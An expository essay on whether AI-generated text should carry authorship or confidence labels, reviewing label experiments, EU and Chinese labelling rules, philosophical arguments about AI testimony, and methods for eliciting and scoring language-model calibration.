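Many readers will treat a label that says AI wrote a text as an epistemic status label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an authorship label makes readers harder to persuade. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

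Most people believed the labels, including 94.6% of those told that the author was AI. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced persuasion by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. Older participants were an exception and moved about three points less when they thought the author was AI.

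The notice called the model an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have put more people off. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so participants who ignored the label were ignoring a fact about authorship that, in this case, was no reason for distrust. The result is more worrying for anyone who hopes authorship labels will protect people from AI propaganda, since there was little sign that the labels made readers more resistant.

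Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* compared true and false texts, which makes it a better test of whether a label helps readers tell them apart. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China read eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from correct information and four from rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice at the top stating that a detector had found the content to be AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

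The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of the false ones, so readers became worse at telling them apart. People with a more negative attitude to AI lowered their ratings of the true posts further. The notice still slightly raised their ratings of the false posts about food safety, but by less than it raised other readers' ratings.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice makes people think of machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and as competent but cold and mechanical, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. The posts had been selected in a pilot study, where people rated the true ones above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle, as Lin and Zhang found.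 The study used only four false posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a policy around it.

The two experiments conflict on whether an AI label affects how accurate a text seems. Participants in the American study read one message each, while those in China saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, which probably made the label more noticeable. Attitudes to AI also differ between the countries. Lin and Zhang cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done everything. On that evidence, "Partly AI-written" is a better label than "AI-generated" for a post with one generated paragraph. None of these studies suggests that an authorship label will lead readers to believe true claims more and false ones less.

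Lin and Zhang propose testing a second notice beside the first, such as "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution". This notice would be a basic epistemic status and would have to be accurate. It would be false for the first parent's post if it were attached to everything AI writes.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties also concern a text's origin. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the text their systems generate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to comply. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) said the marks concern "how the content has been created and its artificial origin". Article 50 also requires people and organisations that use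 AI professionally to tell readers when they publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rules address reliability only through an exception to this second duty. Publishers are exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and checked its facts, or an editor has exercised similar control. A spelling check isn't enough. But readers can't infer from a missing label that anyone checked the facts, because text written by a person needs no label either.

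China has enforced its own rules since 1 September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). AI content must have both a visible label and a hidden one. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require services to keep the visible label on files that users download, copy or export, which should prevent some of the losses that LessWrong's feed-reader user described. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that a senior official at the regulator said the system is meant to establish which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. People who post AI content online must declare it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National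 Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). In China, the first parent would therefore have to declare the school post despite having checked every sentence, while the second, who checked nothing but chose their own words, probably wouldn't.

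## Arguments for and against an epistemic status on AI text

Suppose a language model writes a whole post about school starting times, and a parent publishes it with the label "Epistemic status: about 60% confident that a nine o'clock start would raise marks." Readers can't tell whose confidence this is. The model may have produced the figure when the parent asked for one, or the parent may have read the post and settled on 60% independently. The figure could also come from the company behind the model, if it has tested the model and found that claims of this kind are true about 60% of the time.

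Readers would need to check each of these differently. They can ask the parent in the comments to explain the figure, and ask the company for its test results. A figure from the model is useful only if someone has compared many such figures with the truth. The parent could avoid the confusion by writing, "The model's figure was 60%. Mine is 40%, because the only study comes from another country."

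Jülich (2026) notes in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that some philosophers count a machine's output as a "proxy assertion" when a person or organisation has authorised or adopted it. On that view, a parent who adopts an AI-written post also takes on its epistemic status, though a parent who pastes it in without reading it has adopted very little.

### The testimony argument

The LessWrong user TsviBT thinks a model has nothing like an author's epistemic status to report. TsviBT's 2025 essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* starts from the fact that people can't verify most of what they read, including expert opinions and personal stories, so they have to rely on whoever asserts it. The essay gives several reasons why they can rely on a person but not on AI text.

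People who assert something risk some of their reputation on it. Others remember how often they were right, and judge them separately on different subjects and on remarks that began "this is just a guess but". An author who adds an epistemic status therefore decides in advance how much reputation to risk. TsviBT objects to authors who try to reduce that risk after a mistake by explaining that they were only posting AI output.

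Readers also have to be able to question an assertion. They may want to ask for an example or a definition, or ask which part the author doubts most. They may also want to trace a claim to its origin, so that they don't mistake people repeating one source for independent witnesses, as Carl did with Anna and Ben. TsviBT complains that AI text consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", which hide where claims came from.

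A person's belief comes from a process that continues after publication. The author may later notice a contradiction, run an experiment or publish a correction. TsviBT sees no mind behind AI text that will do any of this, and concludes that people shouldn't share it as though someone had written it.

The essay also argues that people have little reason to post AI text even if they check it first. By its reasoning, they shouldn't post the text if it contains something surprising that they haven't investigated. If they have investigated, they could write something better themselves, and if nothing in it is surprising, there is no point in posting it. But the parent who checked every sentence against the studies may write badly, and findings that no longer surprise that parent may still be news to the school governors. TsviBT is probably right that writing the post by hand would have given the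 parent new ideas, but the governors can use an accurate summary without those ideas.

### Track records, questions and thermometers

A reputation helps readers judge how far to trust an author's labels, and it gives the author a reason to be careful. Readers can get better evidence about a model than about most bloggers, because a developer can test a model on thousands of labelled claims in a day, while a blogger may need years to publish fifty. However, the results apply only to the version tested, and the test questions usually have known answers, unlike many of the questions people write posts about.

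A track record doesn't make the model answerable to anyone. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an entity can make assertions only if those it interacts with can sanction it. Readers can stop trusting the parent or stop paying the company, and either sanction may be enough to encourage care. But these sanctions work only if someone has put their name to the text.

A chatbot will answer questions at any hour and for longer than most authors would, but its answers may not reveal where the original claim came from. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that models' explanations may not reflect what drove their answers. A reader of a posted AI text also usually has to start a new conversation, without the exchange that produced the text. TsviBT would rather see the prompt than the output, but one commenter replied that a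 long exchange can't always be recreated from a prompt. Publishing the whole conversation would help with this.

Another commenter disputed the claim that models don't investigate. The commenter said GPT-5 had worked through a science problem by writing code and correcting itself, and that its only failure was that it learned nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT answered that the essay meant the kind of investigation that creates new concepts. The premise that models don't investigate is the most likely to weaken as models improve, and TsviBT stated it only "as of 2025". But even a model that investigates for days before writing the school post won't return next month to correct it unless someone arranges that.

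A more general reply is that people rely on many things that have no beliefs. They trust a thermometer because someone has compared it with a better instrument and found it accurate to within, say, one degree, even though it has no reputation to lose and can't answer questions or investigate anything. Readers could use an AI's confidence labels in the same way if the labels had a known error.

A thermometer is an imperfect comparison because its error is much the same from one reading to the next, whereas a model might be nearly always right about school law and often wrong about exam marks. Readers need the error rate for the relevant kind of claim. Jülich's deeper objection is that reliability describes a process over many cases and gives nobody grounds for a particular claim. If a usually accurate chatbot calls a politician corrupt, citizens should be able to see the evidence and challenge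 it. He applies this objection only where the stakes are high. For someone deciding whether to read more about school starting times, a known error rate is probably enough.

One commenter on TsviBT's essay compared two hypothetical posts, one containing a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and the other containing Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turns out to have generated both, the number is still a counterexample because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless. A confidence label can partly replace an author's word when someone can test claims of that kind, but it can't make an invented memory count as evidence.

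LessWrong's moderators drew on the essay for their 2026 policy but took a narrower position. They left open whether AI text is testimony, and held only that it isn't the testimony of the human who posts it. The replies above don't affect this position, because even a perfectly calibrated 60% from a model isn't the parent's own estimate. TsviBT argues that the same would be true if future models had minds, and a commenter compared posting AI text to hiring a ghostwriter, which used to be too expensive to cause much trouble. An epistemic status on AI text should therefore identify whose confidence it describes.

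### What labels could add

The main practical reason for labels is that AI prose can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

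More hedges wouldn't necessarily help. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models. It distinguished expressions that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones. Bakhshi told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may partly explain the difference. The human authors, mostly writing for magazines, had no such instruction. The distinction is still useful, because a paragraph about the complexity of school timetables can sound modest without revealing that the figure on exam marks comes from one abstract.

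Readers also can't see what the system checked. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a system may retrieve documents, use software tools and consider several candidate answers before responding, while the user receives only the final text. A sentence based on a study the model opened can sound as confident as one with no source at all. A process claim could let readers distinguish them: "The figures on sleep come from four studies that the model opened. It found no source for the figure on marks." Ideally, software would compile this from a record of the model's searches, so readers wouldn't have to trust the model's own account.

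### How labels could fail

The most common label on AI text is a general disclaimer. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects the disclaimers of several chatbots. Google, for example, warned users that Gemini "may display inaccurate info, including about people". It also offered a feature for double-checking Gemini's responses, and warned that the feature could make mistakes too.

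A notice that appears on every answer may teach a newcomer that chatbots make mistakes, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If they all carry the same warning, an answer with the warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose only 150 answers carry the warning, and 80 of those are wrong. The chance of error is then 53% for an answer with the warning and about 2% for one without. A label that never changes can't separate true claims from false ones, an ability researchers call discrimination.

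A warning can also shift responsibility from the company to the reader. Microsoft warned Bing users that responses might "sound convincing" while being wrong, and told them to check the facts before making decisions. That is sensible advice, but people use a chatbot largely to avoid looking everything up. If the company treats the notice as permission to release a less accurate product, the notice leaves users worse off. This worry is reasonable because advisers in the experiments on moral licensing exaggerated more after a disclosure.

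A wrong label can be worse than none. Suppose an AI report makes 100 claims, ten of them false, and a reader has time to check 30. Checking 30 at random will find about three of the false ones. If the report marks 30 claims as doubtful and eight of the false ones are among them, a reader who checks the marked claims will find all eight. If only one is among them, the reader would have done better choosing at random.

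Even informative labels can do harm if they lead readers to check fewer claims. Suppose the report marks only ten claims as doubtful and two of them are false, which is twice the error rate of the report as a whole. A reader who would otherwise have checked 30 claims and found three errors now checks those ten, trusts the rest, and finds two. Saving the time needed for 20 checks may justify missing an error in a post about school hours, but perhaps not in a medical report.

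The case for labels holds only if the claims a model marks as doubtful are false much more often than its other claims, and if readers focus their checking on those claims without being reassured into trusting the rest too much. General disclaimers can't meet the first condition because they mark every claim alike, so their failure is little evidence against labels that vary from claim to claim.

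### Asserted, denied or undetermined

Jülich proposes that AI systems in areas such as politics, law and health should be allowed to assert or deny a claim only if they can present a "certificate", a record of the grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise, they must answer "Undetermined". He calls this rule the Brouwerian assertibility constraint, after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that something exists without a way of constructing it.

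His example is a fictional cabinet secretary who may have taken bribes from oil companies. The standard for "serious corruption" includes a favour, a payment in exchange for it and a minimum value of $500,000. At first, the records show a payment of between $300,000 and $800,000, and no evidence links it to the favour. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later, a congressional committee finds that the secretary took payments in exchange for favourable leases, and new records show that the payments were worth between $760,000 and $840,000. The evidence now supports every part of the standard, so the chatbot may assert the claim. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold, and the institution that set it has to answer.

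A model could be 90% confident that the secretary is corrupt and still have to answer "Undetermined", because its confidence isn't evidence that a citizen can examine. One proven bribe is enough to establish corruption, but the chatbot could deny it only by ruling out every possible bribe. An innocent politician might therefore remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, which Jülich admits can look suspicious. He suggests also assessing specific allegations, which are easier to refute.

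Jülich proves that a system can guarantee a certified yes or no in every case only if a procedure exists that would settle every case. Where none exists, a company that wants fewer "Undetermined" answers may be tempted to exclude hard questions from the system's scope, so a low rate of those answers isn't necessarily a good sign. The chatbot in his example is hypothetical and untested, and he doesn't solve the problem of picking out each claim in free-flowing prose. A corrupt committee could also supply a valid certificate for a false claim.

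### A certificate for recommendations

Vardi and Sedoc have tested a label for questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Their "reliance certificate" measures how far a model's recommendation holds up when the question changes. It has four tiers of tests:

- Tier 0 repeats the question ten times.
- Tier 1 rewords it without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
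- Tier 2 narrows it in eight ways, for instance from college students to engineering students.
- Tier 3 broadens it or moves to a related case in eight ways, for instance to high-school students.

A recommendation receives "No Warrant" if it changes in tier 0 or 1, "Conditional Warrant" if it first changes in tier 2, "Basic Warrant" if it first changes in tier 3, and "Strong Warrant" if it never changes. A single reversal is enough to fail a tier. The procedure takes about 30 extra queries per recommendation.

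The models' stated confidence often didn't match how stable their answers were. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence, but changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident when choosing whether Spanish or Russian was more useful to learn, but it made the same choice in every test.

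In a test with 100 such questions, about 21 people also answered each one. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had received a higher category. That is encouraging, but people can agree on something false, and a model that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it under every rewording of the question and receive "Strong Warrant".

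The certificate also depends heavily on the model. On the same 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol received "No Warrant" 25 times and Llama 3.1 8B received it 81 times. Vardi and Sedoc also tried six models on another 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed in advance, ten for each category. GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates matched the intended category 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 nano's matched it 30% of the time. Giving every question "No Warrant" would have scored 25%. The certificate is probably most useful for the specific reversals it finds. For example, someone buying for an engineering student would want to know that the recommendation changes for engineers.

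### Marking claims and checks

Confidence labels on individual claims take people a lot of time, but a model can add them almost instantly. Software can also estimate how confident a text sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) includes instructions for splitting an answer into assertions and scoring each from 0 to 1 by its wording. In one example, the claim that a television character changes jobs in a certain episode scores 0.8 when it is introduced with "I think". If the answer allows for either of two episodes, the claim that it was the first scores 0.5. These scores describe only how sure the text sounds, so they would make a poor label by themselves, but they could help an editor find sentences that sound surer than the evidence allows.

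A report with a hundred claims would be hard to read if each one carried a percentage. It might be better to mark only the claims below some confidence threshold, such as 80%, and state the threshold at the top.

Authors can also report who checked the text without estimating whether it is true. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes a scale for AI-assisted research in information theory, the mathematics of communication. At A-0, neither human experts nor proof-checking software has completely checked the essential reasoning. At A-1 an author or collaborator has checked it, at A-2 an independent expert has, and at A-3 software has formally verified it. With rare exceptions, a paper that claims a theorem should reach at least A-1. Even A-3 covers only the verified claim, not the authors' prose about it.

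The table imagines what each scheme might produce for the AI-written school post.

| Scheme | Possible label | What a governor could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Jülich's three statuses | Undetermined whether marks would rise: no studies of similar schools | Look for such a study |
| Reliance certificate | Conditional Warrant: recommends nine o'clock, but eight if most pupils depend on an early bus | Find out how many take the bus |
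| Confidence by claim | More sleep: 85%. Higher marks: 60% | Question the claim about marks first |
| Checking scale, adapted from mathematics | A-0: nobody has checked the reasoning | Ask the parent to check it, or find someone who will |

The checking scale is the easiest to adopt for posts by individuals, because it is clear who is responsible for the label. It would also distinguish the parent who checked every sentence from the one who trusted a chatbot, which an authorship label can't do. But authors can lie about checking, as some did on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jülich's rule suits public institutions with records and appeals procedures, and would be excessive for a blog.

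### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to be "calibrated", to admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This applies even when the evidence conflicts with an official scientific body's position. Anthropic also counts deliberate vagueness as dishonest when it is meant to avoid controversy or placate someone, so hedging every sentence wouldn't satisfy the policy.

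Anthropic applies these rules to sincere assertions but not to "performative" ones, which Claude and the user both know aren't Claude's own view. If a parent asks for a persuasive essay in favour of nine o'clock, Claude may write a one-sided one, perhaps with a caveat. The parent knows the essay isn't Claude's own view, but governors who later read it online don't, and the policy leaves it to the parent to tell them. Claude can therefore follow the policy and still produce a text that badly needs an epistemic status but doesn't have one.

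The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline and ranks below "Do not lie". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises that customisation of its products will never override principles above the guideline level. If "Express uncertainty" is still a guideline, the promise doesn't cover it, and a customised chatbot could hedge less than the default one.

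Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using models as judges, and found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. The study predates Anthropic's constitution. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty among many other topics (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

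A general request for calibration also doesn't specify how a model should weigh evidence. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports that leading models rate an argument lower when it comes from a source expected to oppose it. For example, if a teachers' union known for opposing later school start times published an argument for them, a model might rate it lower than if a parents' group had published it. The model's confidence label would then depend on who published the argument. Loi wants developers to write explicit rules for how models form and express beliefs, so that outsiders can contest those rules.

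### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues think voluntary measures are not enough. They worry more about "careless speech" than about obvious fabrications. Careless speech means confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplifications or bias. Each answer may do little harm, but they expect the errors to accumulate in science, education and public debate. Defamation and fraud laws mostly deal with specific, measurable harms, so they don't fit this cumulative harm well.

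Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law for duties to tell the truth and found few, most of which applied only to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The most promising precedent was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Google's software had produced the suggestions, much as a chatbot produces an answer. Wachter and colleagues propose giving companies that provide language models a new duty to minimise careless speech. The companies would have to align their models better with the truth, draw on a wider and more representative range of sources, and involve the public through open, democratic processes.

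A legal duty to be right would put responsibility on the company behind a chatbot, whereas a disclaimer leaves the checking to the user. But many questions have no settled answer for a court to enforce. Nobody knows whether a nine o'clock start would raise marks at a particular school, so a judge couldn't fairly punish a company because its chatbot answered yes or no. A duty to state uncertainty honestly would be easier to enforce on such questions, because a judge could more easily decide whether the chatbot had presented one foreign study as settled fact.

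## Getting a confidence label from a language model and scoring it

Anyone who wants a confidence label on AI text has to get one from somewhere. Researchers mostly use four methods. They read the probabilities that a model gives its own words, ask it how sure it is, compare several of its answers, or train it to state its confidence. Whichever they choose, they then have to compare the labels with the truth, because a model can write "90%" as easily as any other text. (Whether a label also reflects something inside the model is a separate question.)

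### Reading the model's own probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. To get a label, a researcher reads off the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. If the researcher asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the label is 80%.

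Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the token probabilities multiply. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.60, so it looks doubtful just because it is long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for length, which would bring this answer back to 0.95. Researchers also have to decide which tokens count as the answer, and that choice affects the result.

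In free prose, token probabilities cover the choice of words as well as the facts. A model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" even though both give the same answer. Token probabilities therefore often miss a model's true confidence in free text, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). The paper lists two alternatives, asking the model for its confidence and sampling its answers.

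This method takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but companies often don't release them for their commercial models. It also tends to fail with models that reason before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it out, so the final tokens get probabilities near 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that labels from this method missed the true accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. The labels still ranked answers fairly well. A random right answer had a higher label than a random wrong one about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, and guessing gives 50%.

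### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Alternatively, a second prompt can show the model its answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. Both methods take little extra computation and work with any chatbot.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried both versions on 100 trivia questions with two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They later dropped a question about the origin of French fries because its answer is disputed. Each model got a little over 90% of the rest right. Confidence numbers given along with the answers had an AUROC of 96% for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet, and differed from the true accuracy by only about 3 and 5 points, respectively. The second prompt worked less well for DeepSeek,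 whose average label fell to 78% although 91% of its answers were right.

The wording of the question also affects the label. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in two equivalent ways, once for the probability that it was right and once for the probability that it was wrong. The labels moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed 80%. If an editor checks everything labelled below 80%, whether those answers get checked will depend on the wording of the prompt.

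The most common failure is overconfidence, and training seems to be partly responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text. Developers then train them to follow instructions and produce replies that people like, which makes their calibration worse even when their accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

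A language model's confidence labels can be unreliable even when they are words instead of numbers. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions of uncertainty that match the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust, so a model's "probably" may be even less informative than a person's.

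### Comparing several answers

A model that produces the same answer every time is more likely to be right than one whose answers vary. A researcher can turn this into a confidence label by asking the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens, and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If seven answers out of ten are "Canberra", the label is 70%. Vardi and Sedoc's reliance certificate begins with a similar test.

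Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Using fewer takes less but gives coarse labels. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more, so the only possible labels were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The AUROC was 77% for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet, much lower than when they asked the models for a number. Averaging the two kinds of label brought no reliable improvement.

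Repeated errors are a bigger problem than coarseness. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. As with the reliance certificate, asking again doesn't expose a mistake that the model has learned.

### Training the model to state its confidence

Developers usually train a model to reason by giving it one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence label with each answer, and subtracted from its score the squared difference between the label and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

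Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model labels it 60%, the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If the model labels it 100%, the reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. The 60% label gives the highest average reward for this answer. With an accurate label, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

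A scoring rule is "proper" if the label with the best expected score is always the true probability. Being proper isn't enough for this kind of training, because a model may still score better by giving a wrong answer. Under a logarithmic rule, which is also proper, an answer accurately labelled 50% would earn about −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong and labelled 0% would earn exactly zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their version avoids this problem.

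Changing the rewards also changes what the labels mean. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) wanted a system to emphasise useful facts, so they rewarded true statements more if they were useful than if they were peripheral. Under their rule, the best label for a statement with a 50% chance of being true is 67% if it is useful and 20% if it is peripheral. These labels may suit their system, but they would mislead a reader who took them for probabilities.

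Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After ordinary training, the model's labels differed from its true accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Training with the penalty reduced the gap to 3 points, while accuracy was 62% compared with 63%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the penalty and 46 after ordinary training, so even with the penalty, an 80% label on a new subject could still be far off.

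This method needs access to the model itself and thousands of questions with known answers. It also lengthened replies from an average of 92 tokens to 249, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the label. Leaving out the analysis cut replies to 113 tokens but raised the average miss from 3 points to 9.

*RL-ARC* (2026) uses a reward similar to Damani's and also draws on the confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that further improved models already trained with Damani's method.

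### Scoring 200 labels

Suppose a model labels 100 claims as 90% likely to be true and another 100 as 60% likely. Someone checks them all and finds that 72 of the first hundred and 61 of the second are true.

The calibration error is the average gap between label and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The gaps are 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 and 0.61 − 0.60 = 0.01. The groups are the same size, so the calibration error is (0.18 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points.

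The Brier score is the squared gap between the label and the outcome for each claim, averaged over all claims. Lower is better. Damani and colleagues used the same quantity as a penalty. In the 90% group, each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81 = 23.4. In the 60% group, the total is 61 × 0.16 + 39 × 0.36 = 23.8. Dividing the sum, 47.2, by the 200 claims gives a Brier score of 0.236.

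Suppose the model had labelled every claim 66.5%, the share that turned out true (133 of 200). Or suppose someone had corrected its labels to match the results, changing 90% to 72% and 60% to 61%.

| Labels | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as the model gave them | 0.095 | 0.236 | 56% |
| 66.5% on every claim | 0 | 0.223 | 50% |
| 72% and 61%, after correction | 0 | 0.220 | 56% |

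The uniform label has a better (lower) Brier score than the model's own labels, though it is useless for deciding which claims to check. This can happen because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) splits the score with a standard formula, which starts with the uniform label's score of 0.223, adds a penalty for poor calibration and subtracts a credit for discrimination. For the model's labels, the penalty is 0.016 and the credit is only 0.003, so overconfidence raised the model's score more than separating the claims lowered it.

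The uniform labels and the corrected ones would score equally well on calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can reduce this error towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy every time. Anyone publishing a calibration error should therefore also give the Brier score or the AUROC.

The corrected labels score best because they keep the separation and remove the overconfidence. They are no better than the original labels for choosing which claims to check first, since the order of the claims is the same. With either set, a reader who can check 100 claims will find 39 false ones in the lower group, compared with 33 or 34 by choosing at random. But a reader who sees "72%" on the higher group instead of "90%" will expect 28% of its claims to be false rather than 10%.

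Correcting labels this way takes little work if someone has already checked enough similar claims. The score of 0.220 is slightly too good, though, because the same claims were used to make the correction and to test it. A fair test would apply the corrected labels to new claims.

### How many claims a test needs

Ten claims are far too few to test a 90% label. If the label is accurate, the model will get eight or fewer right about 26% of the time. If the model's true accuracy is only 72%, it will get eight or more right about 44% of the time. A score of eight out of ten therefore does little to distinguish the two cases.

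For an accurate 90% label, the standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / *n*, where *n* is the number of claims. It is about 9.5 percentage points with ten claims and 3 points with 100, so with 100 claims the label will usually be right between 84% and 96% of the time. A result of 72% would be six standard errors too low, so the label would almost certainly be overconfident. But 100 claims are too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 87%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 claims.

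These figures hold only if the claims are independent, so a test that draws many claims from one dataset is weaker than it looks. Each label also needs its own set of claims. A test of 100 claims spread over ten labels has only about ten for each.

### How well current models do

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who test different models on different tasks.

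*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions covering physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and labelled every answer 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

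Accurate models have an advantage on the Brier score, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by labelling every answer 82.7%. Its better score of 0.103 shows that its labels also separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

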